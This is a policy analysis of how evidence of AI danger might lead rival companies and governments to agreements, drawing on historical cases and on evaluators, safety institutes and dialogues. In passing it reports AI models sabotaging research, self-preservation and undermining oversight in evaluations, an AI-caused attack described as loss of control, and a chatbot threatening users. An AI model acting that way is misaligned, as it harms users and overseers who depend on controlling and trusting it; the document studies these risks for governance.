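Companies moved fastest when evidence about their products also changed the rules or losses they expected. DuPont's managers expected stricter limits after the 1988 findings, and reactor owners feared the public reaction to another meltdown. Executives can also act on a technical report within days, because they don't need a legislature's approval. But companies usually wanted their competitors to face the same rules.

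Governments responded more to public anger and to threats to their security. Eisenhower worried about what other countries thought of American nuclear tests, and Nixon accepted an argument about the military value of biological weapons. Scientists had more influence if they could reach the leader, as Meselson could through Kissinger and Velikhov could as an adviser to Gorbachev.

The AI cases fit this pattern. Amodei cited the Hugging Face attack, which exposed weaknesses in a developer's own controls, while government officials cited Mythos, which threatened banks and government databases.

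### Five conditions for an agreement

One account, based on nuclear accidents, the ozone hole and pandemics, lists five conditions that help a warning shot lead to an international agreement: an existing institution can bring governments together, the cause is clear, the harm crosses borders, political interests align, and a remedy is available.

The next table applies four of these conditions. It leaves out political alignment, because the best evidence that governments' interests aligned is usually the agreement itself.

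| Event | Institution ready? | Cause clear? | Harm across borders? | Remedy available? | Binding agreement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fallout, from 1954 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, once tests could go underground | Yes |
| Three Mile Island | Yes | Yes | Almost none | Yes, at home | No |
| Ozone hole | Yes | Disputed | Yes | Not yet | Yes |
| Chernobyl | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fukushima | Yes | Yes | Little | Only costly ones | No |
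| Mythos and the Hugging Face attack | No | Yes | Little so far | Yes, for warnings | No |

Harm across borders is the only condition that matches the outcome in every row. The Montreal Protocol is the clearest exception to the other conditions, since governments signed it while scientists still disagreed about the cause of the ozone hole and good substitutes for CFCs were years away. Whether a remedy is already available may also be the wrong test, because all three binding agreements began with a step that governments could accept: testing underground, cutting CFCs gradually, or promising to give warning.

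But cross-border harm alone does not always persuade governments to cooperate. In May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware, which locked files and demanded payment, infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. Wilkinson and colleagues found that it led to very little international governance, because no institution had the authority to respond or a plan for doing so. They also note that governments mostly fought COVID-19 with separate national measures, even though it killed millions.

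### Does it take a crisis?

Wilkinson and colleagues argue that rapid progress on global AI governance may become possible only when the consequences of inaction are too serious to ignore. They say the response to a crisis also depends on whether leaders present it as a shared threat, whether someone has recognised authority to act, whether procedures already exist, and whether enough powerful groups gain from reform.

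Wilkinson and colleagues' most successful example is the financial crisis of 2007–08. It hurt all the major economies at once, and experts understood how it spread. Governments responded through central banks, finance ministries and the G20, then created the Financial Stability Board and agreed new rules on bank capital. The board replaced an existing forum, so they did not have to build it from nothing. Wilkinson and colleagues infer that an AI crisis would be most likely to produce comprehensive rules if it damaged the economies of all the major powers alike.

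Governments have agreed to several treaties without a crisis, including the 1972 ban on biological weapons. Scharre and Lamberth also count as successes the treaties that kept weapons out of Antarctica, weapons of mass destruction out of space and nuclear weapons off the seabed, and a 1995 ban on blinding lasers. These agreements mostly prevented things that states had not yet done or did not value highly. They are encouraging for a ban on AI systems that nobody has built yet, but less so for a slowdown in a profitable business. The ozone hole frightened governments into restricting the profitable CFC business before any disaster, but CFCs were a small part of DuPont's sales.

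Advocates of an immediate halt to developing more capable AI published a stricter set of criteria in 2026. They ask whether an event is likely, early enough, shocking, sudden and surprising, whether it clearly involves AI and turns people against further AI development, and whether a policy is ready for use. They apply most of these criteria to possible disasters. If AI helped someone start a pandemic, people might be unable to prove it. If AI won battles, armies would want more of it. A long series of cyberattacks might come to seem normal. They conclude that there may never be a warning shot that leads to an adequate response.

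The Hugging Face attack was sudden, and OpenAI eventually traced it to its own model. But it hurt nobody, and President Trump still rejected a slowdown. The most useful addition to the five conditions is whether an event turns people against the technology, because a clear and frightening event can also make them want it. The criteria are too pessimistic about evidence in general, though, because biologists turned against mirror bacteria without any event. The criteria also set such a high standard for success that the incident channel would count as a failure.

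### Which weapons states have given up

Scharre and Lamberth rate more than 40 attempts at arms control, from ancient Indian rules against poisoned arrows to the 2008 ban on cluster bombs. They explain success by how desirable and feasible an agreement is. An agreement is desirable if the weapon seems horrible compared with its military value. It is feasible if the rules are clear, states can follow them, each state can see what the others are doing, and few states need to agree.

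Military value is the most important factor in whether states give up a weapon. Nuclear weapons cause far more suffering than chemical ones, but states have given up chemical weapons more readily because they are less decisive. In wartime, states restrained themselves mainly because they feared retaliation, and whether an agreement was legally binding made little difference. This is mildly encouraging for the voluntary promises that AI companies and governments have made, provided that rivals can see and respond to a breach.

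Simple bans lasted better than rules about permitted uses. Scharre and Lamberth list three agreements that regulated how states used a weapon. The rules on submarines and the 1980 rules on land mines failed, and those on incendiary weapons had mixed success. Complicated treaties sometimes worked, but mostly in peacetime between the United States and the Soviet Union. Several later collapsed as more countries became powerful.

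AI is a poor candidate for a simple ban, because "no AI" is much vaguer than "no gas" and would prohibit too many useful things. A detailed agreement between Washington and Beijing might still work for a time, but the spread of capable models that anyone can download would weaken it, much as the growing number of military powers weakened the Cold War treaties.

### What the cases cannot show

Many of these cases are famous because they ended in an agreement, so a fairer comparison would include more dangers that scientists documented well and governments ignored. The cases are also not independent. American reactor operators had an inspection model ready when Chernobyl happened, and Mythos and the Hugging Face attack influenced some of the same people within months.

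Five yes-or-no conditions can combine in 32 ways, so a table of 14 rows cannot separate their effects. The five conditions and the argument of Wilkinson and colleagues both draw on Chernobyl, so their fit with that case is weak support for either. The column on who changed position also relies on judgements about motives, and leaders often have reason to describe their own motives flatteringly. Experiments avoid some of these problems because researchers can change one thing at a time.

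### Groups facing a hidden threshold

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested whether groups cooperate better when they know exactly where a danger begins. They put 400 students at a German university into 40 groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten at €1 each. Every chip anyone bought paid each member of the group €0.05. If the group bought fewer chips than a threshold, every member lost €15. Students first proposed a group target and made a non-binding pledge of how many chips they would buy, then decided how many to buy.

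When the threshold was 150 chips, eight of the ten groups reached it. When the students knew the threshold but not the size of the loss, which could be anything from €10 to €20, all ten groups reached it. But when the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, groups bought only about half as many chips. Of the 20 groups that faced this uncertainty, 16 were certain to suffer the loss and the other four had at least an 80% chance of it.

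Cooperation collapsed because uncertainty about the threshold turned the game from a coordination game back into a prisoner's dilemma. If the threshold is known to be 150 and everyone else buys 15 chips, a student who leaves out one expensive chip saves €1 but triggers a loss of €15. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 and the group is on course to buy 200, leaving out one expensive chip still saves €1. It costs the student €0.05 in lost payments and raises the risk of disaster by one percentage point, an expected loss of €0.15. Each student therefore expects to gain €0.80 by leaving out the chip.

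Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, then asked how much uncertainty groups can tolerate. Their theory predicted that cooperation would fail once the range of possible thresholds exceeded about 16 chips.

| Possible thresholds | Groups that avoided the loss for certain | Students who bought at least as many chips as they pledged |
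|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The results for the first and last rows match the 2012 experiment exactly, so they probably come from the same groups and do not count as a replication. The three middle rows still support the theory well. Trust also depended on the incentives, since students mostly kept their pledges when breaking them would have been foolish.

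Nobody knows how capable an AI system must be before people lose control of it. If AI developers behave like these students, further evidence that a disaster would be terrible may not change their behaviour much. Evidence about which capabilities make a disaster possible would influence them more, but it might have to be very precise. Companies could agree on a limit of their own, such as a perplexity score, but passing that limit would not itself cause a disaster, so they would need to enforce it with penalties. Barrett and Dannenberg recommend penalties such as the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions for the same reason.

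The experiments may underestimate cooperation in real negotiations. Students played the game for real only once, whereas governments and companies meet repeatedly and can punish cheating. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* also cites research in which groups facing an uncertain threshold still cooperated more than groups facing no threshold.

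### How officials use evidence

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 115 former US Environmental Protection Agency officials, who said they valued public comments with data and technical recommendations. It also cites an analysis of 854 federal rules, in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies may mention a comment mainly to protect a rule in court.

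Tran and colleagues examined 2,664 public comments on 40 American government consultations about AI. Businesses supplied less evidence than other groups did in comments of the same length, although earlier researchers had warned that companies could overwhelm regulators with technical information. Universities, civil society groups and government bodies cited significantly more research and legal sources. The comments show what officials received, but not what persuaded them. Companies can also influence officials in private or by paying for research that others cite.

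Political opponents may not read the same research. In another study that Tran and colleagues cite, only 5% of the scientific papers used by US congressional committees and think tanks had citations from both the left and the right. A report that convinces one party in Washington may therefore never reach the other, which makes an agreement with China less likely to survive an election.

Most surveys on AI measure opinions, not what would change them. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) describes one that compared American voters with AI experts. Both groups favoured regulation, but the voters thought society-wide dangers were more likely and more damaging than the experts did. Staff petitions such as "Pacing the Frontier" have the same weakness, because a signature does not show which evidence persuaded the signer. A trial that randomly assigned different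 evidence to officials or laboratory staff would be more informative.

### When evidence backfires

Evidence that a technology is dangerous often also shows that it is powerful. In the worked example of two developers, a 15% risk of disaster means that a developer does best to pace if its rival paces. But if the evidence of that risk also raised the prize for racing alone from 5 to more than 6, racing would again be better. Soviet leaders saw gene splicing as a source of better weapons, and Mythos may have made China want a similar model. Even a successful attack by AI can increase demand for AI, if the victim buys more of it for defence.

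Rivals also discount warnings from anyone who would profit from the remedy, as European companies did with DuPont and critics have done with Amodei. A warning is more believable if the person giving it loses something by doing so, as when Adamala and Glass turned against the mirror cells they had hoped to build. It is also more believable if its source rejects weak evidence for its own side, as the Ozone Trends Panel did with faulty satellite data.

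Evidence about ways to cheat on an agreement can damage trust even when the people presenting it want the agreement. Bethe supported a test ban, but the theory of muffled explosions that he and Latter presented angered the Soviets and gave American opponents of the ban an argument. Research on ways to hide AI training could have the same effect. Inspectors still need that research, so researchers would do well to publish detection methods alongside it.

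### How much proof should governments demand?

In 2024 Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* that the risks behind any highly committal policy "should meet a high evidentiary standard". California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill that year partly because he wanted rules to rest on empirical evidence. Their concern is reasonable, because a rule against an imaginary danger can do damage and is often hard to repeal.

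In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) reply that demanding a high standard of proof can prevent governments from ever getting that proof. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Researchers also study what is easy to measure, and past experience is a poor guide to accidents that have not happened before. The space shuttle *Challenger* had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. Lawyers even advise companies not to put dangers in writing, because a court might later see the record.

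They also object that the article did not disclose the commercial ties of five of its 17 authors, one of whom was a vice-president at Meta. Those ties are a good reason to read the article carefully, but they do not refute its argument. DuPont had an obvious interest in doubting the damage from CFCs, but in 1983 the best official estimates really had fallen.

Casper and colleagues usefully distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how developers work, for example by making them register models, assess risks or report incidents. Weak evidence can be a reason to delay substantive rules, but it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because they produce more evidence. They list 15 process measures. By their count, as of February 2025 the European Union had fully adopted nine, China three and the United States one.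 Neither China nor the United States required incident reports, and without them an incident channel has little information to carry.

The two sides disagree less than this exchange suggests. Bommasani's group also called for registration, testing and incident reporting, though Casper and colleagues complain that it did not say what regulators should do about these measures. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) likewise counts predictions and historical experience as evidence, along with observed harm.

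The ozone treaties support starting with process rules, since governments first agreed to cooperate on research, then set limits, and later tightened them. The gene-splicing rules started strict and became looser. Both approaches let governments correct a mistake. But the ozone layer thinned over years, and the biologists could test weakened bacteria in a sealed laboratory. If AI systems began to improve themselves quickly, governments might have only months to learn from new reports and would have to choose some limits before the evidence was complete.

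## Which organisations suit which task

A broker can help rivals cooperate on AI in six ways. It can produce evidence, vouch for others' evidence, bring the rivals together, draft terms, check that everyone keeps them, and pass on alerts when something goes wrong. These tasks need different strengths, and most brokers in earlier cases did only one or two of them.

| Task | What the broker needs most | Earlier example |
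|---|---|---|
| Producing evidence | Technical skill and access | Ozone Trends Panel |
| Vouching for evidence | Access, and independence of the money and government of those it judges | Natural Resources Defense Council in Kazakhstan |
| Convening rivals | Acceptance by both sides | Pugwash conferences |
| Drafting terms | Acceptance by both sides and a mandate from those who will sign | UN Environment Programme |
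| Checking compliance | Access backed by legal power | Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons |
| Passing on alerts | Speed, and an official on duty at each end | International Atomic Energy Agency |

Some of these strengths are hard to combine. Companies give the deepest access to people they have chosen, which makes those people less independent. Washington and Beijing most readily accept hosts that have no power over them. A body with legal power usually answers to one government, so a rival government will hesitate to show it secrets.

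Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators often get limited model access, information and time, which makes their results less reliable. The European Union's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access but does not define the term.

The inquiry into the Hugging Face attack had all these problems at first. The outside investigators were originally going to spend two days at OpenAI. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on their third visit, after pointing out gaps, according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. They had so much to read that they had AI agents do a lot of the analysis. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, later said that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, according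 to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

### Companies working with companies

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. Its members fund it. Its main documented result is a March 2025 agreement among members to warn each other about new ways around a model's safeguards, attempts to steal or tamper with models, and model abilities that might help someone build weapons or hack computers. Companies can share such warnings fairly easily because each gains from hearing about a new attack and loses little by describing one. But outsiders cannot see how much the members share, and the forum has no Chinese members.

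In early summer 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models, at their own expense. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports Anthropic's half. Anthropic tested whether models flattered users, helped with misuse, tried to preserve themselves or could undermine human oversight. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini behaved at least as well as Anthropic's own models, but GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 sometimes behaved worryingly, especially when users asked for help with something harmful.

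OpenAI found that Anthropic's Claude 4 models were good at recognising when they were unsure but weaker at resisting users who tried to talk them out of their safeguards, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models*. Anthropic praised OpenAI's o3, which is easy to believe because Anthropic gained nothing by praising a competitor.

The exercise required little from either company because both tested only public models, so it revealed nothing about unreleased models, which matter more in a race. By the time they published their results in August, each company had released a newer model.

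The standards body that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are discussing could make such tests routine. According to Business Today, Altman told OpenAI's staff that the companies would have to create it without relying on the US government to lead. They have not announced its budget, rules or starting date. Writing shared tests would carry less legal risk than setting a speed limit on AI development, given the antitrust problems that Holland & Knight describe. The body's main weakness would be that, unlike the reactor operators' institute, it would have no regulator behind it.

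### METR and Apollo Research

METR began as a project of another research group and became an independent non-profit in 2023. It gets its money from private donors, charities and public bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute, and none from AI companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*.

METR's most useful work for rivals is probably its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR study their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. METR assessed the risk that AI agents working inside each company might act against that company's wishes. METR says the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the report. Four competitors therefore accepted the same outside assessor for the same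 month. However, no Chinese company took part, and METR was not checking a promise to slow down.

METR can also find problems that a company has missed. According to METR, one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and discovered several new vulnerabilities. METR's main weakness is that it has few people to study companies that run thousands of agents at once.

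Apollo Research, founded in London in 2023 with charitable money, tests whether models deceive people or sabotage their work. According to Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, it published notes on two rival models on 5 February 2026. It reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex was better at sabotaging AI research than earlier models, and declined to give a formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo's willingness to withhold approval makes its approval more credible. Its main weakness is that it needs each company's permission to test a model before release.

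### What Anthropic and OpenAI allow

In September 2026 Amodei and Altman both promised outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a team from METR had begun to receive it. The team's six members have company computers, office space and much the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic's employees can talk to them as they would to a colleague working on the same problems. METR's other staff cannot see what the team learns.

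CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three levels of access, and only METR has the highest. Evaluators at the lowest level do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is at this level and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators at the middle level learn more and can publish without approval. METR's team has similar publication rights.

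OpenAI announced its arrangements a month later in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose Apollo Research, METR, the non-profit laboratory Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside AI models. Each has a specific job. METR, for example, will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, so the company is closer to a contractor than an inspector.

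The table compares the three agreements with the most detailed public terms.

| Term | Anthropic with METR | OpenAI with Apollo Research | OpenAI with Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team or duration | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| What evaluators may study | Most of what Anthropic's risk assessors can see | Agreed claims about particular models and periods | A handful of models, selected tests and past records |
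| Whom they may talk to | Employees generally | Employees OpenAI has approved | Researchers OpenAI has approved |
| What the company may withhold | Customer data, privileged legal information and model architecture | Information it cannot share for technical, security or intellectual property reasons | Any access beyond the original terms |
| What they may publish | Their findings, with narrow redactions that they may criticise | Their conclusions, though OpenAI may remove confidential evidence | Their findings on released models only, with redactions |

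OpenAI's terms fall well short of Altman's promise. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, points out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee approaches Apollo's team without approval, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. Apollo also cannot publish what an employee says unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

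OpenAI replies that nobody has yet set standards for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors may ask to speak to more employees. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI has also agreed not to hide information from Apollo just because it is unfavourable. Transluce will give its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and can take disputes to that committee.

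In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules and commitments. Amodei wanted embedded evaluators mainly for that purpose. This is the most serious omission for a rival, which would need that information before slowing down too.

The terms have improved, though. OpenAI said in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it reviewed and approved outside assessors' publications. Apollo and Transluce now control their own conclusions, although OpenAI can still remove some of the evidence. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic says this does not accurately describe all its discussions. More than 200 researchers had signed a letter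 in September demanding independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. The public pressure may have helped METR get better terms ten days later.

### Can evaluators judge a company they depend on?

Anthropic is paying Accenture, a consulting firm, to evaluate its models. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) notes that Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's programming tool. Critics compare such arrangements to companies paying the accounting firms that audit them. Anthropic says pooled or government money would be better, but that neither is available yet.

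Some evaluators avoid the problem by refusing payment. METR takes no money from AI companies, and Transluce is working at OpenAI unpaid, although OpenAI covers its computing costs. OpenAI said in 2025 that its payments to assessors never depend on their results.

Evaluators who refuse companies' money still depend on them for access. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". The Hugging Face investigators gave some evidence of that cost. They stood by their findings, but said they feared discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in after an accident, and that this fear influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

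Employees may also be afraid to help evaluators. OpenAI fired three safety researchers, one of whom, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the outside investigators. According to thezvi, OpenAI said it fired them for improperly sharing information during outside safety work. Even if OpenAI was right about that, its other employees may now be more careful about what they tell evaluators.

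A partly dependent evaluator can still be useful. In the worked example with a 15% risk of disaster, a developer should pace if it thinks its rival is at least 29% likely to pace. Suppose the developer starts at 20%, and an evaluator then reports that the rival is pacing. If the evaluator would clear 95% of honest companies and 20% of cheats, the developer should raise its estimate to 54% and pace. If the evaluator would clear 70% of cheats, the estimate rises only to 25%, and the developer should keep racing. The report changes the decision as long as the evaluator would clear fewer than about 59% of cheats.

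An evaluator that often makes mistakes can therefore still persuade a rival, but only if the rival knows roughly how often it makes them. Nobody has measured the error rate of embedded evaluators.

It would help if companies paid into a common fund according to their size and a public body assigned the evaluators. To protect their secrets, companies have also considered barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. That would make matters worse, because it would be harder for the same team to compare rivals, and that comparison is what made METR's exercise with four companies so useful.

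Evaluators also have no legal power. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control, according to ITPro. A court can order OpenAI to hand over its records, while Transluce can only ask for more access and report it if OpenAI refuses.

### Government institutes

Britain opened its AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, in November 2023 and put £100 million of public money into its early work. The institute tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before the model's release in June 2024 and shared the results with its American counterpart, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*. This is one of the few public examples of one government giving another evidence about an unreleased model. The institute has plenty of technical skill,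 but it depends on companies agreeing to let it test their models.

The American institute grew out of President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency, and taxpayers fund it. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced in August 2024 that Anthropic and OpenAI would give the institute access to major new models before and after release. The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025.

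In June 2026 Trump ordered agencies to design a voluntary scheme in which developers would let the government examine their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The order focuses on cybersecurity and rejects compulsory licences, according to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026).

The American institute would be a poor judge between the United States and China because it is part of the American government. In September 2025 it reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were less capable and less secure than American ones, and the commerce secretary presented this as proof of American dominance. After that, Chinese officials had little reason to accept the results, even if the tests were sound.

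Singapore's institute is much smaller but easier for both sides to accept. The government set it up at Nanyang Technological University in 2024 and funds it. In 2025 it led a joint exercise in which several countries' institutes tested AI agents in different languages. Employees of leading American and Chinese companies have also attended Singapore's meetings on safety research. But Singapore's government has no authority over the leading American and Chinese developers, so the institute can only invite them to take part.

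Nine countries and the European Union held the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. Each member pays for its own work. Members have tested the same models together to find out why their results differ, which is useful preparation for any agreement that relies on tests. But China is not a member, so the network mostly helps friendly countries agree with each other.

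China's official counterpart is the China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025. It is a coalition of universities, laboratories and state research institutes and seems to have little money or staff of its own. At Shanghai's World AI Conference that July, it brought Chinese and foreign experts together to discuss safety. Foreign institutes can talk to it, but they cannot easily tell whether it speaks for the government.

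The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, another Chinese body, has produced more evidence. It helped lead the November 2026 study by Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, which found that most of the 24 countries examined were better prepared in their institutions than in technical testing or verification.

Concordia AI is a private social enterprise founded in Beijing in 2020. According to GCSP, it worked with the Shanghai AI Laboratory on a framework that requires tests for extreme risks before a model's release. Its annual reports are among the easiest ways for English-speaking readers to follow Chinese safety research. It can explain each side to the other, but it cannot commit the Chinese government to anything and would probably struggle to publish findings that embarrassed Beijing.

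### Do unofficial talks change anything?

Chinese and Western groups have held about a dozen unofficial or semi-official discussions on AI since 2023, according to The Korea Times. The discussions differ in who takes part and how close the participants are to people in power.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety began in England in October 2023. A non-profit now called the Safe AI Forum organises them with mainly philanthropic funding. In Beijing in March 2024, leading Western and Chinese scientists, including Bengio and Andrew Yao, agreed on "red lines" that AI should not cross, such as copying or improving itself without human approval. The statement shows that scientists from rival countries can agree on specific limits, but the participants already take the danger seriously and cannot bind any company or government.

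The talks between the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing are older and closer to officials. Brookings relies largely on donations, while Tsinghua is a state university. Their experts have discussed AI in national security since 2019. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, credit these meetings with helping to prepare the official talks in Geneva in May 2024. The main weakness is that the experts' influence depends on whether their governments want to listen.

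Pugwash has the longest record. The industrialist Cyrus Eaton paid for its first conference in 1957, and donors and national groups have supported it since. Its best documented result on nuclear testing is the 1962 proposal for sealed seismic stations. Its main weakness as a broker on AI is that its expertise and reputation come from work on nuclear weapons.

Sceptics can make a good case that such talks achieve little. The Geneva meeting ended badly even though experts had been preparing for five years. The two governments then held no official talks on AI risks for about two years, while the unofficial talks continued. Alarm over Mythos did far more to restart official talks than another meeting of experts did.

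The talks may still have made the restart easier, because governments that suddenly want to cooperate need people who know each other and subjects that both sides have already discussed. In 2026, Brookings published a report on the risks of AI in the hands of groups outside government. In May, Bessent said that Washington and Beijing would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists and other such groups. The report probably did not cause this, since the subject is obvious to both governments, but it gave officials a starting point.

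Thorbecke suggests a more modest goal for these meetings, which is for each side to learn what the other fears and what it is doing about it, without having to trust the other. By that standard, the dozen meetings have probably been worth their small cost. Neither government can use them to find out what is happening in the other country's secret projects, because the participants often do not know themselves.

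### The United Nations and a Chinese alternative

The United Nations is more widely accepted than any other body that might draft an AI agreement. Its scientific panel on AI took about 11 months to publish its first findings, which is fast for the UN but too slow to warn anyone about an accident. The UN's main weakness is that the United States opposes giving it authority over AI. The General Assembly cannot bind members in any case, and the United States, China and Russia can each veto Security Council decisions.

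China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025 and suggested Shanghai as its headquarters. Beijing was still promoting it in September 2026, along with two UN initiatives. The organisation has no documented safety results yet, and its funding is unclear, though China would presumably provide much of it at first. It might help poorer countries get and manage AI, which many of them want more than they want limits on its development. But the United States is unlikely to let an organisation in Shanghai judge American companies, just as China would reject one run from Washington.

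### What nobody is doing yet

The ratings below are judgements based on each organisation's record and current powers. "Good" means the organisation could do the task now, and "partial" means it could do some of the task or would need better terms.

| Body | Produce evidence | Vouch | Convene rivals | Draft terms | Check compliance | Pass on alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Partial | Poor | Good, for its members | Partial | Poor | Partial |
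| Mutual tests by OpenAI and Anthropic | Good | Partial | Poor | Poor | Poor | Poor |
| Proposed industry standards body | Poor | Poor | Partial | Partial | Poor | Poor |
| METR, Apollo Research and other evaluators | Good | Partial | Poor | Poor | Partial | Partial |
| British institute | Good | Partial | Partial | Poor | Poor | Partial |
| American institute | Good | Poor in China | Poor | Partial | Poor | Partial |
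| Singaporean institute | Partial | Partial | Good | Partial | Poor | Poor |
| International network of institutes | Good | Partial | Poor | Partial | Poor | Partial |
| Chinese association and Concordia AI | Partial | Poor in the US | Partial | Partial | Poor | Partial |
| International Dialogues on AI Safety | Poor | Poor | Good | Partial | Poor | Poor |
| Brookings–Tsinghua talks | Poor | Poor | Good | Partial | Poor | Poor |
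| Pugwash | Poor | Poor | Partial | Partial | Poor | Poor |
| United Nations | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Poor | Poor |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Poor | Poor | Partial | Partial | Poor | Poor |

The largest gap is in checking compliance. METR has inside access to some American companies, but no organisation has similar access in both the United States and China. Outsiders can download many Chinese models and test what they can do, but these tests don't show what the developers are training next.

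The United States and China could partly fill this gap without admitting each other's inspectors. Each could send evaluators into its own companies, and a third country could test the evaluators. Singapore's institute, for example, could train models with hidden faults, send them to American and Chinese teams, and publish how many faults each team found. The OPCW does something similar when it sends test samples to the chemical laboratories it relies on. Such a test would show whether a team was competent, but not whether its government would let it report a violation honestly.

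No organisation has both the acceptance and the mandate to draft a joint limit on AI development. The scientists at the International Dialogues could suggest wording, and Singapore could host the negotiations. But only the US and Chinese governments can authorise negotiators, and they have so far agreed to little more than a dialogue and an incident channel.

Cross-border alerts are the easiest gap to fill. According to GCSP, California requires developers to report critical safety incidents, New York sets a deadline of about 72 hours, and Chinese frameworks also call for rapid reports. These reports go to domestic authorities, and someone still has to pass them to other countries. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh found that sharing risk information across borders and holding joint exercises to practise it were among the clearest weaknesses in the countries they studied. The United States and China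 could begin by naming the officials who will staff their channel and testing how long a warning about a simulated accident takes to reach them.
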